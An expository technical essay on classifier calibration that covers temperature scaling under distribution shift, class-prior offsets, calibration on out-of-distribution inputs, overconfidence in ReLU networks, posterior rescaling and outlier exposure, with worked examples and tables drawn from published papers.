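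Suppose there are two equally common classes, and let t be the logit of the first class minus that of the second. For points in the first class, t follows a bell curve with mean m and variance s². For points in the second class the mean is −m and the variance is the same. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of the first class at a given t are 2mt/s². The softmax uses t itself as the log-odds. With κ = 2m/s², this means

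confidence = 1/(1 + exp(−|t|))

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−κ|t|))

when κ is positive. The network is calibrated if κ = 1, overconfident if κ is smaller and underconfident if it is larger. The best temperature is 1/κ.

This explains how confidence can rise while accuracy falls. If m = 2 and s² = 4, then κ = 1 and both the accuracy and the mean confidence are 84%. If noise in the inputs then doubles the variance to 8, the two bell curves overlap more and accuracy falls to 76%. But the logits also spread farther from zero, so the mean confidence rises to 86%. Here κ is 0.5 and the best temperature is 2.

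In a graph network, the links matter as well. Bahi considers a network that averages the features of each point's neighbours, and writes h for the share of links that join points of the same class. If the network is calibrated on a graph with share h₁ and then used on one with share h₂, his formula gives

κ = (2h₂ − 1)(1 + 4h₁(1 − h₁)ρ) / [(2h₁ − 1)(1 + 4h₂(1 − h₂)ρ)]

where ρ measures how far apart the classes are compared with the noise in the features. Take ρ = 1 and h₁ = 0.8. If h₂ is 0.6, neighbours are less informative than before and κ is 0.28, so answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right only 60% of the time. If h₂ is 0.9, neighbours are more informative, κ is 1.6, and the same answers are right 90% of the time. A shift can therefore cause errors in either direction. In simulations, the formula's best temperatures had a correlation of 0.99 with the ones fitted using labels from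 the new graph.

The formula assumes the same κ for the whole graph, in which case one temperature can correct everything. On five real graphs, Bahi added noise to the features and compared temperatures fitted on the original and the noisy data:

| Graph | ECE, no scaling | ECE, T from original data | ECE, T from noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 14.5% | 20.6% | 2.2% |
| amazon-ratings | 8.5% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
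| tolokers | 13.2% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| minesweeper | 12.3% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| questions | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Compared with no scaling, the temperature fitted before the shift improved calibration on four of the five graphs and worsened it on the other. Bahi calls such a temperature "simply wrong", which is fair only if the aim is perfect calibration.

The exception, roman-empire, fits the pattern of the advertising data and Swin-Tiny. Without added noise its confidence was 7 points below its accuracy, so a temperature fitted on the original data would tend to raise it. As the noise increased, the gap went from −7 to +57 points, and any such rise then made the error larger. (The paper states that the gap never changes sign, but these figures show that it did here.)

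The last column uses labels from the shifted data. With these labels, a single temperature brought the ECE below 2.5% on every graph, including two graphs with more than two classes. This suggests that the main difficulty on these graphs was finding the right temperature, rather than the limits of using only one. However, the noise had the same relative strength throughout each graph. On a mixture of clean and noisy points, a single temperature would have the same problem as on a mixture of sharp and blurred images.

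### When the class frequencies change

A change in class frequencies can leave the ECE at zero and still make the confidence wrong for every patient. Suppose the two classes in the example with T = 2.16 are "sick" and "healthy", and were equally common in the calibration set. The classifier is right on 80% of each, and its confidence is always 0.80. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 800 are sick:

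| Answer | Sick patients | Healthy patients | Share right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sick" | 640 | 40 | 94% | 0.80 |
| "Healthy" | 160 | 160 | 50% | 0.80 |

In total, 800 of the 1,000 answers are right, which matches the confidence of 0.80, but confidence is 14 points too low for "sick" and 30 points too high for "healthy". Refitting the temperature on the clinic's patients would give 2.16 again, because the lead is still 3 and the accuracy is still 80%.

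The clinic needs an offset instead. The odds of being sick are four times as high as in the calibration set, so it should add ln 4 = 1.39 to the logit for "sick" after dividing by the temperature. The scaled lead is also 1.39 (3/2.16). For patients the classifier labels sick, the offset doubles the lead to 2.77 and raises the confidence to 0.94, which is correct. For the others, the offset cancels the lead and the two classes tie at 0.50, which is also correct.

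The clinic has to apply the temperature before adding 1.39. If it added 1.39 to the raw logits without the temperature, "healthy" would still lead by 1.61, with a confidence of 0.83 for answers that are right half the time. A fitted temperature is therefore still useful after this kind of shift, but it is not enough by itself.

The ECE stayed at zero only because the classifier was equally good at recognising both classes. Suppose instead that it recognises 95% of healthy patients and 65% of sick ones. With equal class frequencies, its accuracy is again 80%, and calibrated confidences would be 0.93 for "sick" and 0.73 for "healthy". At the clinic, its accuracy falls to 71% because most patients are sick, and it recognises sick patients less well. Its mean confidence rises to 0.84 because it predicts "sick", its more confident answer, more often. The same offset corrects the probabilities,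 but only 40% of the patients labelled healthy are healthy, so the corrected classifier would call every patient sick. This would raise its accuracy to 80%, but it would misclassify every healthy patient.

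## Calibration on inputs that belong to none of the classes

Unlike a blurred photograph of a cat, a photograph of a bicycle has no correct label when a classifier's only classes are animals. Hendrycks and colleagues trained image classifiers on four datasets and fitted their temperatures on held-out training images that included no such outliers. They then measured calibration on a mixture of ordinary test images and outliers, counting every answer on an outlier as wrong. The outliers included random noise, computer-drawn blobs, textures and photographs of places.

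The results were as follows:

| Dataset | Classes | RMS error | MAD error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house-number digits) | 10 | 22.3% | 10.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19.4% | 12.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 14.7% | 11.3% | 73.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | 200 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 64.9% |

Both calibration errors were measured on the mixture after temperature scaling. The AUROC comes from the same paper's detection tests, which did not use temperature scaling. It is the chance that a random outlier gets a lower confidence than a random ordinary image, so 50% is no better than guessing.

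The SVHN classifier separates outliers from digits almost perfectly but has the highest RMS error, while the Tiny ImageNet classifier has the lowest RMS error but is the worst at separating outliers from its own test images. This is possible because the AUROC depends only on which confidence is higher, whereas the calibration error depends on how far the confidence on outliers is above zero. A classifier with many classes tends to be less confident on all inputs, including outliers. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports a mean confidence on other image datasets of 72% to 73% for a network trained on SVHN and 53% to 59% for one trained on CIFAR-100.

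### Whether "calibration" is the right word

Guo and colleagues compute the accuracy of a bin by comparing each predicted class with the true class. An outlier's true class is not one of the classes the classifier can predict, so no prediction for it can be correct, and one can argue that calibration is undefined for it.

Some researchers treat calibration separately from how uncertain a classifier is on unfamiliar data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, describe calibration as agreement between forecasts and long-run frequencies, and treat high uncertainty on unfamiliar data as a second quality. The benchmark in *What classifiers know what they don’t?* (2021) measures the ECE only on data from the training domain. For other data, it measures how well an uncertainty score detects that data, so that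 the classifier can abstain.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a classifier in use will receive both inputs that belong to its classes and outliers that don't, and should give calibrated probabilities on both. A doctor who reads "90%" beside a diagnosis wants to know how often such diagnoses are right, and a diagnosis is just as wrong when the patient has a disease outside the classifier's list as when the classifier confuses two listed diseases. The definition of calibration requires only that each answer be marked right or wrong, and any answer on an outlier is wrong. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) also counts every answer on an outlier as wrong and repeats the test, with equal numbers of outliers and ordinary images.

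In practice the two views overlap. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then tested them on a mixture of digits and letters and plotted accuracy against confidence. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) does the same with a mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Its methods had the lowest error on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but no clear advantage on the mixture.

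*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) uses "calibration" in a third way, with a separate definition for outliers. Confidence should match accuracy on ordinary data, but on outliers the output should be highly uncertain over the classes. A ten-class classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 on an outlier is as uncertain as it can be, but it is still 10 points overconfident in the mixed test because none of the classes is correct.

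The formula for calibration error applies unchanged to a mixture of ordinary images and outliers, so it seems reasonable to call the result a calibration error. But the result depends on the particular mixture as well as the classifier, and it cannot show which of the two groups the error comes from. Reporting the calibration error on the ordinary images separately, along with the mean confidence on the outliers, would show this.

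### The share of outliers decides the result

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 ordinary images a confidence of 0.95 and gets 950 of them right. It gives half of all outliers a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.5. With 1,000 outliers, 1,500 inputs have a confidence of 0.95. Only 950 of those answers are right, so accuracy is 63.3% and the gap is 31.7 points. The other 500 inputs have a gap of 50 points, since none of those answers are right. The RMS error is

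√(0.75 × 0.317² + 0.25 × 0.5²) = 0.371

or 37.1%. With 200 outliers, accuracy at a confidence of 0.95 is 950/1,100 = 86.4%, and the RMS error is 16.6%. Nothing about the classifier has changed.

| Outliers added | Accuracy at confidence 0.95 | RMS error | MAD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 92.7% | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| 200 | 86.4% | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.3% | 37.1% | 36.3% |
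| 5,000 | 27.1% | 61.1% | 60.4% |

The MAD error follows a simple rule when the ordinary images are calibrated. If a share s of the inputs at confidence c are outliers, accuracy there is (1 − s)c and the gap is sc. Averaging over all inputs gives

MAD = (share of outliers) × (mean confidence on outliers)

The mean confidence on outliers here is 0.725, so the MAD error is 0.5 × 0.725 = 36.3% with 1,000 outliers and 0.725/6 = 12.1% with 200. When outliers are rare, the RMS error is much larger than the MAD error because the error is concentrated in a small group of inputs.

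The calibrated confidence depends on the proportion of outliers among the inputs. For an input that the classifier cannot distinguish from an ordinary image, it is 0.86 if there is one outlier for every five ordinary images and 0.63 if there is one for each. Similarly, the correct probability at the clinic with more sick patients depended on how common the disease was there, which a clinic can often estimate from its records. Outliers are harder to account for, because people who deploy a classifier seldom know in advance how many there will be or what they will look like, and an experimenter who adds them has to choose both.

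A low calibration error on the mixture also doesn't prove that the classifier distinguishes outliers from inputs that belong to the classes. With 1,000 of each, giving every input a confidence of 0.475, the overall accuracy on the mixture, would bring the error to zero.

### Why a temperature fitted on ordinary images cannot repair this

Temperature scaling fits the temperature T on a calibration set that contains only ordinary images, so the number of outliers in the test data doesn't affect T.

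Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) point out in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble* that the best temperature depends on the ratio of wrong to right answers in the calibration set. In the example, the ordinary images have 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones, a ratio of 1 to 19. Adding 1,000 outliers raises the number of wrong answers to 1,050, which is more than the number of right ones. A temperature that suits the ordinary images will be far too low for the mixture.

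Choosing a higher temperature doesn't solve the problem either, because the same T applies to every input. Suppose the classifier in the example has ten classes and gives equal probability to the nine it doesn't predict. At T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.59 and a confidence of 0.5 falls to 0.25. With 1,000 outliers, the RMS error drops from 37.1% to 13.0%, but ordinary images now have a confidence of 59% and an accuracy of 95%. With only 200 outliers, the same temperature raises the RMS error from 16.6% to 27.0%.

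Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, measured mean confidence before and after temperature scaling. They fitted T on images from the same source as the training data, and averaged the results over ten trials:

| Training data | Test inputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5% | 54.6% |
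| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 74.5% | 66.9% |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 82.3% | 87.6% |
| MNIST | Clothing | 66.3% | 75.2% |

For the CIFAR-10 network, scaling lowered the confidence on outliers by about 8 points and on ordinary images by less than 2, because a moderate temperature lowers middling confidences more than those near 1. This is an improvement, but the classifier still gave scenes a confidence of 67%, even though none of its classes could be right. The AUROC for house numbers rose only from 95.8% to 96.1%, so the outliers were hardly any easier to tell from ordinary images.

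Scaling made the MNIST network's calibration worse. Mean confidence rose on every set, so the fitted temperatures were generally below 1. The network must have been slightly underconfident on digits, and correcting this added 9 points to its confidence on pictures of clothing. The same thing probably happened to the advertising network and the satellite encoder Swin-Tiny under shift.

The last obstacle is the softmax's minimum confidence of 1/k, which no temperature can lower. Even if every outlier received exactly that minimum and the ordinary images were perfectly calibrated, the RMS error would be about

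√(share of outliers) / k

With equal numbers of outliers and ordinary images, the floor is 35% for two classes, 7.1% for ten and 0.7% for a hundred. It can explain only a small part of the 22.3% error on SVHN. Most of that error must come from outliers with a confidence far above 0.1.

Other measures of confidence have no such floor. Hendrycks and colleagues mention applying a sigmoid to the largest logit, which gives a number between 0 and 1. This measure depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training doesn't fix because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Another option is to add a reject class for inputs that belong to none of the others. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this for detecting outliers and found that it worked less well than the usual softmax confidence, even after training with outliers.

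### Near-certainty far from the training data

Hein and colleagues prove a stronger negative result, that many common networks make predictions with almost full confidence on inputs very unlike the training data. The proof applies to networks built from linear layers (such as convolutions), average or max pooling, and the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This includes the ResNets in earlier sections but not Vision Transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

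A ReLU network splits the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input x and multiply all its numbers by α. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it later. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some point the line stays in one region for good. From there on, the lead of the top class over any other class l is

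α·dₗ + eₗ

where dₗ and eₗ are constants for that direction. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, dₗ is positive for almost every direction. The lead then grows without limit, and the confidence

1/(1 + Σ exp(−(α·dₗ + eₗ)))

approaches 1.

Temperature scaling divides each logit α·dₗ + eₗ by T. For any finite T, the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit as α increases, so confidence still approaches 1, but at a larger α. With two classes and an unscaled lead of 0.5α, confidence reaches 99.9% when the scaled lead is 6.9, which happens at α = 13.8 if T = 1, at 27.6 if T = 2 and at 138 if T = 10. Only an infinite temperature would prevent this, and it would also give every class a probability of 1/k on ordinary images. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor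 would not catch these inputs.

Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network assigned 99.9% confidence to one class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied noise by 2,000 and found that temperature scaling lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence only from 98.7% to 98.4%. The AUROC for using confidence to separate test images from noise was about 10% both before and after temperature scaling, so the network was usually more confident about the noise than about a photograph from its test set.

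Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and a real image can't lie arbitrarily far from the training data. They are still concerned, because when they forced the scaled-up noise back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. They also changed each pixel of noise images by up to 30% of its range to maximise the network's confidence. The mean confidence reached 100% on all four networks, although the altered images looked nothing like the training data.

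These images were found by deliberate search or constructed artificially. On unaltered images from other datasets, the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was between 74% and 80%, compared with 95% on its own test images. The theorem therefore shows that temperature scaling cannot give a general guarantee, but it doesn't predict how confident a network will be on an ordinary image of something outside its classes, such as a bicycle.

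Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network behaves differently. Its logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from the data, all the bumps fade to zero, so the logits become equal and the probability of each of the k classes approaches 1/k.

Kristiadi and colleagues keep the ReLU network but consider many plausible values for its weights instead of a single one. With two classes, let m be the lead of one class's logit over the other's at the original weights, and v the variance of that lead across the plausible weights. The confidence is then approximately 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), where

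z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

The square root acts like a temperature that varies by input. Far from the training data, the lead grows in proportion to α and its variance in proportion to α², so the square root grows at the same rate as the lead and z levels off. If the lead is 0.5α and the variance is 0.25α², confidence levels off at about 83% as α grows, whereas with a fixed temperature it would approach 100%.

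Applying this only to the last layer cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on the scaled noise from 98.7% to 17.4%. Confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9% on house numbers, a larger drop than temperature scaling achieved, and from 97.1% to 92.8% on ordinary images. The result on noise somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Kristiadi and colleagues used unscaled noise to decide how widely the weights should vary. The method also failed on MNIST, where confidence on scaled noise stayed at 99.9%, and their proof covers only classifiers with two classes.

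### Posterior rescaling

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a simple way to remove the floor of 1/k. After temperature scaling, they stretch the range of possible confidences, from 1/k to 1, onto the range from 0 to 1. A linear function ap + b does this if a/k + b = 0 and a + b = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = 1/(1 − 1/k), and the rescaled confidence is

r = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

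The paper calls this posterior rescaling. It needs no outliers and no fitting, because the number of classes, k, is known. It applies only to the predicted class, since any class with a probability below 1/k would get a negative value.

The amount that rescaling takes off a confidence p is

p − r = (1 − p)/(k − 1)

This is largest for an input at the floor, which loses the full 1/k, and zero for an input with a confidence of 1. It also shrinks quickly as the number of classes grows:

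| Classes | Confidence 0.5 becomes | Confidence 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.899 |
| 200 | 0.497 | 0.899 |

On the mixture of ordinary images and outliers, rescaling reduced the RMS error from 22.3% to 20.8% on SVHN and from 19.4% to 17.8% on CIFAR-10, both of which have ten classes. It reduced the error from 14.7% to 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 12.0% to 11.9% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In the example with 1,000 outliers, rescaling would lower the error from 37.1% to 34.9% for a classifier with ten classes and to 36.9% for one with a hundred.

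These gains are small because high-confidence outliers do the most damage, and rescaling barely changes their confidence. Confidence on the scaled-up noise stays at nearly 100%. Rescaling also doesn't make outliers easier to detect, because it keeps inputs in the same order of confidence.

Rescaling improves calibration on outliers, but it makes a previously calibrated classifier underconfident on ordinary images by (1 − mean confidence)/(k − 1) on average, where k is the number of classes. With ten classes and a mean confidence of 0.95, that is 0.6 points, which hardly matters. With two classes, the effect can be severe. A confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.6, although 80% of those answers are right, and a confidence of 0.5 becomes zero, although half are right. Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration only on classifiers with ten or more classes, so their results don't support rescaling a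 two-class diagnosis.

### How many outliers the test contained

The appendix of the outlier exposure paper states that the calibration test used equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers. The published errors are hard to reconcile with this and fit much better with one outlier for every five ordinary images, the ratio the paper gives for its detection tests.

Temperature scaling should leave the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on ordinary images close to its accuracy. The MAD error of 12.6% is then at least the share of outliers times their mean confidence. If half the inputs were outliers, their mean confidence could be at most about 25%, well below the 55% and 67% that Kristiadi and colleagues measured for a similar network after temperature scaling. If a sixth were outliers, the limit would be 76%, which is compatible with those measurements.

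The effect of posterior rescaling provides a second check on the ratio of outliers to ordinary images. The network that Hendrycks and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 classifies about 95% of ordinary images correctly. If the mixture had equal numbers of outliers and ordinary images, accuracy would be 47%. Mean confidence could exceed accuracy by at most the MAD error of 12.6%, so it would be no more than 60%. Rescaling would then lower mean confidence by at least 0.40/9, or 4.4 points, and the MAD error by about as much. With one outlier for every five ordinary images, accuracy would be 79%, mean confidence about 92%, and the reduction 0.9 points. The reported MAD error fell by 0.9 points, from 12.6% to 11.7%.

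This is strong evidence but not proof, since it rests on rounded averages. If the ratio was one to five, temperature scaling did worse than a reader who assumes equal numbers would infer from the published errors. The CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence on outliers would have been around 75%, and an equal mixture would have given a MAD error of about 38% and an RMS error at least as high. The results would also not be comparable with those in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, if that paper used equal numbers as it states.

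## What outlier exposure in training does to calibration

Outlier exposure changes the network's weights, so it can lower confidence on outliers without lowering it as much on everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues take a trained classifier and train it further on two kinds of image at once, the labelled images of its own classes and a large auxiliary set of outliers. They minimise

(average NLL on labelled images) + λ × (average penalty on outliers)

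where the number λ sets the weight of the second term. The penalty on one outlier is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the network's output:

−(1/k)(ln p₁ + … + ln pₖ)

This penalty is the average NLL the network would get if the outlier's label were chosen by rolling a fair k-sided die. Such a label is unpredictable, so the penalty is lowest, at ln k, when the network gives every class a probability of 1/k. If a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 0.95 on an outlier and splits the rest equally, the penalty is 4.68, compared with a minimum of ln 10 = 2.30. The slope of the penalty with respect to class i's logit is pᵢ − 1/k, which is 0.85 for the top class and −0.094 for each of the others, so a training step lowers the top logit and raises the other nine.

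Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. They fine-tuned most of their image classifiers for ten epochs (passes over the labelled training set) at a low learning rate. To choose λ without looking at the test outliers, they made separate outliers from random noise and from altered training images, for example by averaging two photographs or shuffling the patches of one. They also kept λ small enough that accuracy hardly changed, and on CIFAR-10 the error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%.

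### The ideal solution

A network that minimised this objective perfectly would have a simple output. Write p_in(x) for how common images like x are among the labelled images, p_out(x) for how common they are among the training outliers, and p(y|x) for the true probability of class y if x is an ordinary image. If the network gives class y the probability f_y, images like x add

−Σ [p_in(x) p(y|x) + λ p_out(x)/k] ln f_y

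to the objective, where the sum runs over the classes. The NLL is a proper score, so this expression is lowest when each f_y is proportional to the bracket in front of its logarithm. The brackets add up to p_in(x) + λ p_out(x), and dividing by this total gives

f_y = w p(y|x) + (1 − w)/k, with w = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ p_out(x))

The network's output is a weighted average of the true class probabilities, with weight w, and a uniform distribution over the k classes, with weight 1 − w. When an image is unlike any training outlier, w is 1 and the network gives the true probabilities. As an image becomes far more typical of the outliers than of the ordinary training images, w approaches 0 and the confidence approaches 1/k.

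Calibration on a mixture of ordinary images and outliers requires something very similar. Let o be the number of outliers per ordinary image in the mixture, and suppose that they come from the same source as the training outliers. Every answer on an outlier is wrong, so the chance that the predicted class ŷ is right is

p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + o p_out(x)) × p(ŷ|x)

The ideal confidence has λ where the true chance has o, so λ = 0.5 suits a mixture with one outlier for every two ordinary images. It also includes an extra term, (1 − w)/k, because the softmax probabilities must sum to 1 across the classes.

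Posterior rescaling, which stretches confidence from the range 1/k to 1 onto the range 0 to 1, nearly removes the second difference. It turns the ideal confidence into

w × (p(ŷ|x) − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which is exactly w if the class of every ordinary image is certain. The table shows the results for ten classes and λ = 0.5 when the predicted class has a true probability of 0.95 on ordinary images:

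| p_out(x)/p_in(x) | Ideal confidence | After rescaling | Chance of being right, 1 outlier per 2 ordinary images | Same, 1 per 5 | Same, 1 per 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.630 | 0.633 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.242 | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.317 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.117 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.009 |

With one outlier per two ordinary images, the rescaled confidence is within a percentage point of the true chance in every row. With other ratios, it is still close to the true chance in the first and last rows but far from it in the middle rows, where an image could plausibly be of either kind. If a network separates the two kinds of image well, few images fall in the middle rows, so the choice of λ matters little.

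The correction w differs for each input, so a single temperature T can't replace it. Temperature scaling uses only the logits, and ordinary training doesn't push the logits to contain information about w. The NLL on labelled images puts almost no weight on inputs where p_in(x) is close to zero, so it barely constrains the network's output on them.

The same is true of the full objective wherever p_in(x) and p_out(x) are both close to zero, so outlier exposure can't guarantee anything about inputs that resemble neither set. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become nearly certain far from the training data. Their theorem depends on the architecture, not the training objective, so it still applies after exposure. A real network also falls short of the ideal because it learns from a finite sample and, here, is fine-tuned for only ten epochs.

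### What the calibration experiment found

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect on calibration using their classifiers for SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They kept one copy of each classifier unchanged and fine-tuned another with outliers. For Tiny ImageNet, the outliers came from the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 22,000 classes. For the other three, they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. The researchers then fitted a separate temperature for each copy on held-out ordinary images and tested both copies on a mixture of ordinary images and new kinds of outlier.

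| Measure | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS error, temperature only | 22.3% | 19.4% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| RMS error, with exposure | 4.8% | 9.3% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| MAD error, temperature only | 10.9% | 12.6% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| MAD error, with exposure | 2.4% | 5.6% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Soft F1, temperature only | 52.1% | 39.9% | 52.8% | 62.9% |
| Soft F1, with exposure | 87.9% | 69.7% | 65.8% | 72.2% |

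Outlier exposure cut the RMS calibration error by 78% on SVHN, by about half on CIFAR-10 and by a little over 40% on the other two datasets. The classifiers trained with and without exposure each had their own fitted temperature, so this improvement is in addition to what temperature scaling achieves.

The true improvement may be slightly larger on the datasets with many classes, because sampling noise in bins of 100 images can add as much as 0.0025 to the squared error. For Tiny ImageNet, subtracting the full 0.0025 from both squared errors would give a fall from 10.9% to 4.8%, instead of from 12.0% to 6.9%.

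With posterior rescaling as well, the errors after exposure were:

| Dataset | RMS error | MAD error | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.0% | 1.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.7% | 4.1% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.1% | 6.4% | 66.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6.9% | 4.8% | 72.3% |

Without exposure, rescaling lowered the RMS error on SVHN by only 7%, from 22.3% to 20.8%. After exposure, it lowered the error by more than a third. This is expected from the ideal solution, because exposure moves the confidence on outliers towards 1/k, where rescaling has the most effect. With 100 or 200 classes, rescaling still makes almost no difference. For SVHN, the remaining error of 3.0% is close to the lowest the test can measure, because noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated classifier with 95% accuracy an error of about 2.2%.

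Fitting a temperature after outlier exposure partly reverses the effect of the exposure. Some ordinary images look a little like outliers, and exposure makes the network less confident about them than its accuracy on ordinary images would justify. A temperature fitted only on ordinary images tends to correct this by raising confidence, but it also raises confidence on outliers. The harm is limited because an output that gives each of k classes a probability of 1/k stays the same at any temperature. Confidence still rises on outliers whose outputs are only partly flattened. For example, if a ten-class network gives an outlier a confidence of 0.30 and splits the rest equally among the other classes, a temperature of 0.7 raises the confidence to 0.43.

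### Checking the share of outliers again

The SVHN results after outlier exposure are the clearest sign that the test used one outlier for every five ordinary images, instead of the equal numbers stated in the paper's appendix. The classifier separated outliers from ordinary images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.96%, so nearly every bin in the test would contain only one kind. In a bin of outliers, accuracy is zero and confidence is at least 0.1, because there are ten classes. If half of the inputs were outliers, the MAD error would be at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, and the RMS error at least √0.5 × 0.1 = 7.1%. The reported errors are lower, at 2.4% and 4.8%.

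With one outlier for every five ordinary images, the minimum errors would be 1.7% and 4.1%, which fit the reported values. Rescaling lowers the confidence of an outlier already at the minimum confidence by 0.1. This should reduce the MAD error by close to 5 points if there are as many outliers as ordinary images, and by at most about 1.7 points at the lower ratio. The error fell by 1.4 points, which also fits the lower ratio.

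The CIFAR-10 results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. If the classifier is calibrated on average on ordinary images, a MAD error of 5.6% on an equal mixture would mean that its mean confidence on outliers was at most 11.2%, just above the minimum of 10%. But it still gave some outliers high confidence. A confidence-based detector set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 images among the outliers would also have flagged 28% of the ordinary images.

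All of this remains an inference from the published numbers. If it is correct, one can estimate how confident the classifiers were on outliers. With temperature scaling keeping confidence close to accuracy on ordinary images, the mean confidence on outliers can be at most six times the MAD error:

| Dataset | Highest possible mean confidence on outliers, temperature only | Same, with exposure |
|---|---|---|
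| SVHN | 65% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68% | 39% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 54% | 29% |

If the share of outliers was lower, the absolute benefit of outlier exposure on an equal mixture would also be larger than the published errors show. For SVHN, the MAD error on that mixture would be up to 33% without exposure and 5% to 7% with it.

In the appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues also report training a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from the start instead of adding them in fine-tuning. Its error rate was 4.26%, against 5.27% for the fine-tuned network. The share of ordinary images flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers was 6.15%, against 9.50%. The paper gives the same two figures, 6.15% and 9.50%, for the networks' RMS calibration errors. This looks like a copying error, because two different measures would hardly agree to the second decimal place for both networks,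 and the paper's calibration table gives 9.3% for the fine-tuned one. These calibration figures are therefore not evidence that training with outliers from the start improves calibration, though it may well do so.

### Choosing the outliers

The outliers used in training will usually differ from the ones a classifier meets later, which nobody knows in advance. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) treats this difference as a central problem of outlier exposure. The network learns the p_out(x) term in the formula for w for one set of outliers and needs it for another.

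Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure can help even when the outliers used in training are very different from those used in testing. Training with pictures from the web helped the SVHN classifier, which recognises house numbers, reject emojis and photographed letters. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the emojis and other icons, the share of digits wrongly flagged fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The classifier probably needs only a rough representation of digits to reject an icon.

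Variety mattered more than the number of images. The researchers exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to some of the classes of CIFAR-100 and measured detection with the AUPR, a score from 0 to 100% that takes into account how rare outliers are:

| Outliers used in training | AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
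| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Outlier exposure worked almost as well with only 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images as with the whole collection. However, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier.

Artificial outliers worked much less well than real images. When the training outliers were ordinary images with added noise, the network learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network trained to produce examples near the boundaries between classes raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further fine-tuning on real images raised it to 97.2%.

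Using real photographs as training outliers also leaves gaps in what a classifier can detect. After this exposure, the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC was 99.8% for scenes but only 76.5% for one kind of random noise and 65.1% for another. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in training, detection improved for the hardest ones and got slightly worse for noise. If a classifier is expected to encounter both camera faults and unfamiliar objects, its training outliers should probably include examples of both.

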